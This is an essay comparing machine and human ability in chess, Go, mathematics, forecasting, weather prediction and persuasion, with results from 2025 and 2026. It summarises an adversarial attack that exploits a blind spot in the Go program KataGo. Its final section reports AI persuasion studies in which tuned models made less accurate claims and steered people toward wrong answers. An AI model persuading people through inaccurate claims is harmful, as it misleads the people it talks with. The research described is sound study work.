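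Recent work suggests that better methods can close part of the gap. Developers had little reason to use data sparingly while they could easily collect more. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how well a language model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They estimated that techniques much like those in the 2026 data-efficiency contest could match the usual methods with about a fifth of the data, a gain similar to the contest's. About seven improvements of that size, each building on the last, would make up a factor of 100,000, but nobody knows whether that many remain to be found.

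Machines can also make up for a lack of experience by doing more computing. EfficientZero, a program from 2021, learned to play Atari video games at a human level from two hours of play, but it also worked through a huge number of imagined situations. Cannell describes AlphaZero's training in Go as 100,000 rounds of 4,000 positions each, which makes 400 million positions, or about a hundred times a professional's experience. He mistakenly gives the total as 4 million, and so thinks AlphaZero needed only about as many games as a professional plays in ten years.

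The human lead therefore looks more like a weakness of present methods than a limit on machines. Machines improved in 2025 and 2026, with no sign that they were about to level off below human ability. None of the brain's known physical advantages explains the lead either. Storing memory in the synapses saves energy, but a computer can make the same adjustments to its connections by using more power.

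## How far machines have passed people where answers can be checked

The physics of computing does not limit machines to the human level. Their lead over people is easiest to measure in chess and Go, where the rules determine who wins.

### The gap in chess

Chess ratings predict results. When an opponent's rating is D points higher, a player can expect to score this much per game, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half:

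1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, puts a beginner's chess rating at about 800 and a world champion's at about 2800. In May 2026, the chess program Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 by CCRL (2026), which tests programs by playing them against one another. A champion rated 2800 could expect to score about one point in 300 games against Stockfish, for example from two draws and 298 losses. Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882, the highest rating any person has reached, could expect about one point in 190 games.

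The size of this gap is uncertain because the programs on the list play only each other, so the two ratings come from separate groups of players. If the testers added 300 points to every program's rating, the predicted results of games between programs would stay the same, but the gap between Stockfish and the champion would appear 300 points wider. Ratings also vary with the type of game. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, CCRL rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 in February. At 2800, the champion would be expected to score about one point in 1,800 games against it.

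More matches between people and chess programs would show how much better the programs are, but top players have had little reason to play such matches. Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, lost 4–2 to the program Deep Fritz in 2006, and programs have become much stronger since.

### Handicaps in Go

Go offers a more direct measure. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed to make the game even measures the gap in skill between the players.

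Go professionals used to say that a top player would need a three-stone handicap against God, who would never make a mistake. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, both without a handicap. Later programs were far stronger, and some analysts came to think the best professionals might need six stones against them.

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won two of three games against KataGo, a leading program, in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Shin had chosen the handicap himself. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin thought that people had no chance in an even game but that he would be the favourite with three stones. Two stones gave him an estimated lead of about 18.5 points at the start.

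| Game | Result | Points KataGo gained from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shin resigned when 28.8 points behind | 47.3 |
| 2 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 3 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

KataGo gained ground in all three games, including the two it lost. Some of this was Shin's choice, since a player who is ahead can give up a few points to avoid a risky fight. But in the first game, KataGo's unusual second move made a month of his preparation useless, although he thought the move itself lost about a point.

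The conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with a two-stone head start. After the match, he was not confident that he could beat such a program consistently.

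The old guess of three stones held up better than the newer guess of six, but it was about perfect play, and KataGo does not play perfectly. Shin might need three stones or more against a perfect player, or against KataGo if it had more time.

The match also shows that the size of KataGo's advantage depends on how it is measured. The best human would lose almost every even game, yet a head start worth about 5% of the board was enough for Shin to compete. If Go were like farming, where 5% more wheat is worth about 5% more money, KataGo's advantage would be modest, but it is close to total in a contest where the winner takes everything.

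### How people improved

Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, said that without ten years of training with AI, people would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. Shin's second game supports this. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he played a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake. The sequence, which players learned from AI, settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up.

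Minkyu Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement among professionals in general. In a 2023 paper, they used a strong program to grade 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo appeared, and players also tried more new moves.

Go is more than 2,000 years old, and generations of professionals had devoted their lives to it, but professionals still improved a great deal after a few years of studying a program's games. This shows that a game's best human players can be well short of what a human brain can do. Part of KataGo's lead over the professionals of 2016 was knowledge that people could learn once a person or program had found it.

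### A weak spot in a superhuman player

Programs can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would not. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that a program they had trained to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Amateurs could beat the attacking program. It beat KataGo by steering the game into unusual positions in which KataGo's stones formed a large ring. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it.

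Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions, but in 2024 the researchers found that new attacks still worked.

A rating averages over the positions that opponents usually reach, so it is a poor measure of play in the positions they usually avoid. KataGo remains far stronger than people at Go as people normally play it. Someone who needs a machine to be reliable against a determined opponent would want a test designed to find the machine's worst results.

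### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky places the village idiot and Einstein close together on the scale of intelligence, with the mouse far below. If he is right, a machine that reaches the level of an ordinary person should pass the best people soon afterwards.

AI Impacts argues that the range of human ability is wide. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study found that the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Machines also took a long time to progress from the level of poor human players to that of the best.

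| Game | Progress by machines | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | From a rating of 1300 to 2800 | About 40 years |
| Go | Across most of the range from beginner to top professional | About 25 years |
| Checkers | From challenging a respectable amateur (1952) to beating the second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | 42 years |
| Jeopardy!, a television quiz | From the level of a weaker champion to beating the best | 2 or 3 years |

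The quiz figure covers only the top of the range, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range would have taken at least ten years. Most of the examples are board games, which may not be typical.

The two pictures partly measure different things. Human brains all have almost the same design, so few changes would be needed to turn one person's mind into another's. By that measure people are close together, but their performance can be far apart. In chess, human ratings span 2,000 points, and Stockfish is perhaps another 1,000 above the champion, so its lead is about half the human range. Chess ratings cannot place the mouse on the same scale.

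A wide range of human ability does not show that there is much room above it, as noughts and crosses illustrates. AI Impacts adds that every generation inherits some new harmful mutations, so people would differ in ability whether or not large improvements were possible. Similarly, comparing bent bicycle wheels with straight ones does not show how fast a bicycle could go.

Chess programs gained about 37 points a year as they rose through the range of human ratings from 1300 to 2800. If the ratings of people and programs are comparable, programs have gained about 34 a year since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A barrier near the level of the best human should have slowed this progress, but there is no sign of one.

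### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics requires more varied thinking than board games, which have fixed rules and a limited set of moves. AI began to solve some of the best-known problems in mathematics in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model settled a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed about distances between points. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

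Six months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that the important points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. If they do, mathematicians can say much more precisely how the prime numbers are spread out. Many results in number theory had depended on assuming the hypothesis was true.

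Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge chose the starting point, Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier field. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me".

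The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Programmers have written several versions in different languages, so a mistake in one would probably not appear in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean cannot check whether the theorem stated at the top of a file matches the famous one, so people had to compare the two and look for hidden assumptions. The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day.

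People could be certain that the proof was correct long before anyone understood it. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. At ten seconds a line, reading the Lean code without a break would take about five and a half years. But within a week Anthropic had used Claude to reduce the proof to 76,000 lines, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, so much of the original length came from how Claude had found the proof rather than from the theorem itself. At the same pace, someone could read the shorter version in a little over five working weeks, although following the argument would take longer.

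Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that AI might help to prove it in 2050. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown colleagues a draft of a rival proof, written without AI, and mathematicians are still working through its 900 pages. If it is correct, a person was able to prove the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's advantage was mainly speed.

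### Results with less guidance

People did much less to guide the results OpenAI published on 6 October. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Retraction Watch reported that the model produced 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. People have to check the other 400 or so by reading them.

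The model made progress on only about 9% of the problems. A mathematician who spent a year on one problem might have done better on it. But no mathematician could have made progress on 372 problems in the same time, and few would have known enough to attempt problems in so many areas.

In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly. A clay cube, for example, has the overall shape of a ball because it can be reshaped into one without tearing, but it doesn't match the ball smoothly until its corners are smoothed away. In three dimensions or fewer, a space with the overall shape of a sphere always has a smooth match as well. The model constructed four-dimensional spaces, called exotic spheres, for which no smooth match exists.

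A single exotic sphere is enough to refute the conjecture, and Lean has confirmed the main result. The argument spans six papers dated 4 December, so mathematicians have had little time to learn why it works. OpenAI credits the result to the model, but it is less clear than in Alpöge's case how much the company's staff steered the work.

Machines can now solve problems that the best mathematicians could not solve for decades. It is harder to tell whether they do so with ideas that people could not have had. Tao said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two existing areas. Understanding AI notes that the first version of the proof was too long and rough for anyone to judge whether it contained such ideas. If it does, that would be evidence against the suggestion that AI trained on human writing can only recombine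 human concepts. If the proof is instead an enormous calculation built on Stepanov's idea, it would be more like the work of a very fast and patient person.

### Measuring tasks by human time

Famous problems show what AI can do at its best, but not how its general level is changing. To measure that change, METR gives a set of tasks, mostly in software, to people with relevant skills and records how long each task takes them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of forty-hour tasks, its time horizon is eight hours.

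The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a set of harder tasks. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months on average. Recently, the horizon has doubled about every 3.6 months.

The horizon mainly measures how large a piece of human work a machine can take over. A model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a task in a fraction of that time. The figure also doesn't mean that the model is better than people, because skilled people can do most of these tasks if they have long enough.

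The tasks also differ from most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer scores the original tasks, that none involves dealing with other people or AI systems, and that mistakes rarely do lasting damage. He also thinks the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative. Horizons are much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, though they have grown at a similar rate.

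### When people no longer provide the scale

Estimates of a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, become less precise as models improve. To make them, testers need tasks that the model fails, and these now take people days. In January, METR (2026) raised its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an example from April in which the estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

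Nobody METR tested completed some of the hardest tasks, so METR had to estimate how long those tasks would take a person. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

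METR's times are also biased for tasks that only some people finished, because METR averages the successful attempts and leaves out people who gave up and might have needed much longer. Allowing for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect their rate of growth. That rate could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest.

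A test with a maximum score can't measure improvement beyond that score. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of François Chollet's puzzles, gives the player unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does and how to win, and the score depends on how few actions this takes compared with people. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%.

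Astra achieved its perfect score with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, below the 79% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so almost a third of the perfect score depended on the software around the model. Still, Chollet designed the test to measure learning efficiency, and people's lead on it nearly disappeared in eight months, while machines took decades to cross the human range in chess.

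The perfect score does not show how efficiently Astra learns, because a model that needed slightly fewer actions than people and one that needed a tenth as many could both score 100%. The number of actions would be more informative. If Astra had not practised on similar games, that number would allow a comparison of its learning speed with people's, which could test whether people are near the limit.

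Head-to-head contests have no maximum score, so a better program can show its improvement by beating the previous one. But the resulting ratings measure only how often one player beats another, and they can miss differences in ability near perfect play. Two chess programs that never made a serious mistake would probably draw every game and so have equal ratings, even if one understood the game much better.

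Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has steps of equal size. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody can say whether a model improves as much when its test score rises from 40% to 50% as when it rises from 80% to 90%. Claims that AI has made a big leap, or that its progress is slowing, depend on such comparisons. Existing measures can still show which of two systems is ahead, as the Mohs scale shows which of two minerals is harder.

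People can often recognise a correct answer they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can check with a pencil that 83 × 97 is right. A Lean proof works the same way on a much larger scale. Checking answers can therefore show that a machine has gone beyond the best people, but not by how much. How long a problem has stayed open is only a rough guide to its difficulty, since that also depends on how many people have worked on it.

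### Which tasks have room above people

Machines can exceed the best humans in chess, Go and parts of mathematics. They play both games far better than any person, and they have produced mathematical results that experts thought were decades away. A computer can easily check the answers in these tasks, so a developer can let a model attempt a problem millions of times and reward it whenever it succeeds.

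Progress has been fastest where answers can be checked. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found that improvement had sped up on three of its measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, agents could finish only 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, even though METR had measured much longer time horizons.

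In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants.

Machines may be weaker at judgement than at tasks with checkable answers because developers have no easy way to check judgement. If so, machines could eventually exceed people at judgement by as much as they do at chess. Another possible explanation is that good human judges are already near the limit, as Noah Smith suspects of everyday advice. This does not fit METR's examples well, because the models did worse than people, and a limit near the human level would only stop them from doing much better.

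The explanations are easier to tell apart on a task where machines at least match people. The task should also have answers that nobody can check when they are given but everyone can check later. Forecasts can be checked this way because the event eventually happens or doesn't.

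## How far machines can pass people at forecasting and persuasion

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting or at persuasion. The best human forecasters were still clearly ahead of AI then, but by the summer of 2026 the best AI systems were about as good. AI has already beaten experts at persuasion in written conversations.

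### Brier scores and superforecasters

Some forecasting contests use the log score, and others use squared error, called the Brier score. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. Anyone can get an almost perfect score by forecasting whether the sun will rise, so organisers give everybody the same questions or adjust the scores for difficulty.

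From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence services sponsored a forecasting tournament. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues gave the name "superforecasters" to roughly the top 2% of forecasters in it each year. Most of them did well again the following year, so their success was not just luck.

In 2015, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times. Both groups could read the same news, so the ordinary forecasters must have been much less accurate than public information allowed. The superforecasters may also have been less accurate than it allowed.

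### The contests of 2026

Many early claims that AI had caught up with superforecasters were based on tests using questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by the forecasting site Metaculus, casts doubt on these results because the answers can leak into a model's training data or search results. A fair test needs questions about events that have not happened yet.

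ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses such questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and ask about events such as elections. A computer generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for superforecasters. If AI scores kept improving by 0.016 a year, the institute expected AI to match superforecasters in late 2026.

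AI caught up sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news and then combines forecasts from several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

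The human forecasts in this comparison come from thirty-nine superforecasters, who made them once, in July 2024. The institute uses statistics to compare them with the forecasts of AI systems that later answered different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the forecasters worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better when they discuss questions in teams and update their answers. The institute planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026.

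Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows every forecaster a recent market price for each market question, and a price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a chance of about 36%. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the price, on the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

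| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying the price would have. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest to showing that they could beat the price, but with so many entries, about two would get that far ahead by chance alone. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so the tie on these questions is partly due to forecasters starting from the same number.

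Metaculus compares AI systems with a new group of people each season. In the spring of 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions given to the AI systems. The AI systems could not see their answers. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best AI systems into another. A team's score is roughly 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability that team gave to what happened divided by the probability the other team gave.

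| Season | AI team's average score | AI team's typical probability for what happened |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% below the professionals' |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% below |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% below |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% below |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% below |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% below |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the summer gap was far too small to show that the professionals were really better. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system.

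On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hundreds of people and AI systems had competed to forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for about $2,000. It beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

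The Cup is weaker evidence than the professional contest. It has only about fifty questions, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that people took the top two places in the spring Cup, with an AI system third. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the people from the spring top ten were in the top ten. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such placings to exhibition matches.

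### Profits from trading

Some developers cite profits instead. One developer of the forecasting system Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

A trader who bet everything on each of 16 fair coin tosses would have a one in 65,536 chance of turning $35 into about $2.3 million. Among a few hundred thousand such gamblers, several would probably succeed, and journalists would hear only from them. The developer probably had an advantage, since AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, but the story cannot show how much of the profit came from luck.

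Profits also depend on the other traders. A forecaster far from the limit can make money from worse forecasters, while even a perfect one would make nothing in a market where prices were already right. Astral Codex Ten's author asked whether the developer could repeat the feat and was told no, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits. Another system, FutureSearch, made 6% on $100,000 between June and early September, a less exciting result but one that needs less luck.

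### What a tie can show

A tie between machines and the best human forecasters doesn't settle whether machines can go far beyond people, because the scores at that point don't show how much further machines can improve. Suppose the best people have a Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better, and machines improve by 0.016 a year. If the lowest possible score is 0.075, machines will stop improving about four and a half months after the tie. If it is 0.041, they will keep improving for two and a half years, until their score is about half that of the best people.

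Continued improvement beyond the best people would settle whether AI can exceed human ability at forecasting. ForecastBench offers some evidence of this. On the questions it generates from data, AI systems matched the superforecasters in May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July. But these questions suit machines, because looking up many past figures helps answer them. Several of the entries also came from the same developers, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its results fit parity better than a clear AI lead.

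Metaculus's results look more like evidence of a limit. The AI team gained about 19 points in the roughly nine months to spring 2026. At that pace it would have been about seven points ahead by the summer, but it was still level. But two seasons are too few to show a plateau. The team's score also fell by nine points between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, although AI models were certainly not getting worse then.

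The professionals may be improving too. Human forecasters now use AI for research, and in an experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made participants' forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. If professionals adopt each improvement in AI, the two teams could stay level for years while both get much better. To detect this, researchers would need people who forecast without AI, or a way to compare the difficulty of questions from one year to the next.

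Disagreement between forecasters is another clue that they haven't all reached the limit. Good forecasters with the same information tend to agree, and two who had both reached the limit would always give the same probability. When two forecasters disagree, the Brier score of their average forecast is lower than the mean of their two scores by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. Two equally accurate forecasters who always differed by 20 percentage points could therefore each lower their score by 0.01, about an eighth of the superforecasters' 0.081, by averaging their forecasts.

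In the spring contest, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins, so the two teams' forecasts differed. On some questions, forecasts differ little. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Averaging the two AI forecasts would improve on the mean of their individual scores by less than 0.0001.

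Some AI systems still cannot read web pages that people can, and some apply probability incorrectly. If systems with these faults can match the best people, fixing the faults should help them do better than those people, unless the faults hardly affect their scores. *Telling the Future* concludes that AI forecasters are not close to the limit of their ability. It also argues that judgement matters less in forecasting than it once seemed, because people often rely on it when research would take too long. Preseen's system did this kind of research when it read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels.

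Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since no live contest has shown AI meaningfully ahead of a trained human team. They expected people to keep up because there was little room left for improvement, but the results do not yet show whether that is the reason or whether machines have only just caught up. Nobody has tested the best AI systems against superforecasters who discuss each question and have good tools, the kind of human team they expected to do best.

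### Conditional and long-range questions

Both contests leave out much of what people want to know about the future, including conditional forecasts. A government choosing a policy needs to know, for example, how crime would change if it cut the police budget. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI had probably improved since but was still behind the best superforecasters.

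Even a correct conditional forecast may not show whether one event would cause another. If a bad economy makes voters choose the opposition, a bad economy will be more likely when the opposition wins, whether or not its policies do any harm. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what difference the change makes.

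Researchers could also use such a game to estimate the limit on forecasting, because they could replay it from the same position many times, which they can't do with a real election. If one side won 700 out of 1,000 replays, the best forecast would be about 70%, and researchers could measure how far people's and machines' forecasts were from it.

Forecasts over several years are harder to test because the results take years to arrive. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage in longer-range forecasts, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this.

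People and machines can also make the same mistake. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but forecasters had underestimated AI progress year after year. They usually start from how often something has happened in the past, which works badly when the pace is changing. Both people and machines still seem to forecast AI progress much less accurately than is possible, even when their scores are the same.

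### The weather

Scientists know more about the limit in weather forecasting, because the atmosphere follows known physical laws and they can simulate it repeatedly. In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, restarted a simple computer simulation of the weather from the middle, typing in a value rounded from 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other.

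A system is chaotic if small differences grow in this way. Suppose the error in a weather forecast starts at 1 unit and doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 100 units. The forecast will stay useful for about 13 days. Halving the initial error adds only two days, and making the measurements ten times as precise adds less than seven.

This kind of growth makes long forecasts difficult but sets no final limit, since each further halving of the initial error would still add two days. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere does have a limit, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. A mistake about one thundercloud spreads within hours, while a mistake about a storm system a thousand kilometres wide takes days to grow. Suppose present measurements allow a ten-day forecast, the next improvement in detail adds two days, and each later improvement adds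 half as much as the one before. No amount of detail would then extend the forecast beyond 14 days.

The usual estimate of the limit for useful weather forecasts is about two weeks. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. Even more precise measurements can add only a little more.

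An AI experiment has put this estimate in doubt. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would have improved the 2020 forecasts of GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. The changes cut GraphCast's errors at ten days by 86% on average, and its forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days. But the same changes cut another AI model's errors by at most 21%, so much of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Finding the changes also required knowing how the weather turned out, which a forecaster can't know in advance.

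Expert forecasters had not reached the limit of how well hurricanes can be predicted. AFP reported in November 2026 that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Weather forecasts in general have gained about a day of lead time per decade since the 1980s, so an extra day is a large improvement.

Experienced forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center make its official forecasts by comparing the results of several models. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, found that through 6 September of the 2026 season, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths up to 30% more accurately than the official forecasts at five days ahead, and predicted storms' strength about as well. Some of the remaining error in the official path forecasts could therefore be reduced, even though trained people had made them with some of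 the best tools in the world.

A similar lead could appear in political forecasting, but the hurricane result does not show that it will. Hurricane models learn from decades of detailed records of the same physical process, while every war has different leaders and weapons. Unlike hurricanes, people also react to forecasts. A poll that shows a candidate far ahead may lead supporters to stay at home.

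### AI against expert persuaders

Even a skilled speaker can fail to persuade a listener who has good reasons not to change their mind. The audience therefore limits how persuasive a machine can be, and nobody knows where that limit is. Experiments can still show whether machines persuade people better than experts do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when they chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000.

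In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. The comparison favoured AI in one respect, because the canvassers had to type, whereas they normally meet people face to face. In person, tone of voice, eye contact and the awkwardness of refusing someone at the door could narrow the gap.

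The effects of such conversations fade, but some can last at least a month. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. At the one-month follow-up, 36 to 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for signs that AI persuasion was levelling off. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), they showed 25,982 people single messages from 24 models. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the difference came from whether messages were coherent and on topic, and the best models' messages almost always were already.

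That plateau applied to larger models writing one fixed message. In the conversations, training a model specifically for persuasion increased its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. The most persuasive methods led the models to make more factual claims, but less accurate ones. Some of the gain therefore involved a loss of honesty, so a persuader who has to remain truthful may not be able to become as persuasive.

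Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests. An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, reported in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), comes closer to testing it. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while a person or an AI model tried to influence their answers by text. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, the AI model was more successful than the human persuaders, and the quiz takers earned less as a result.

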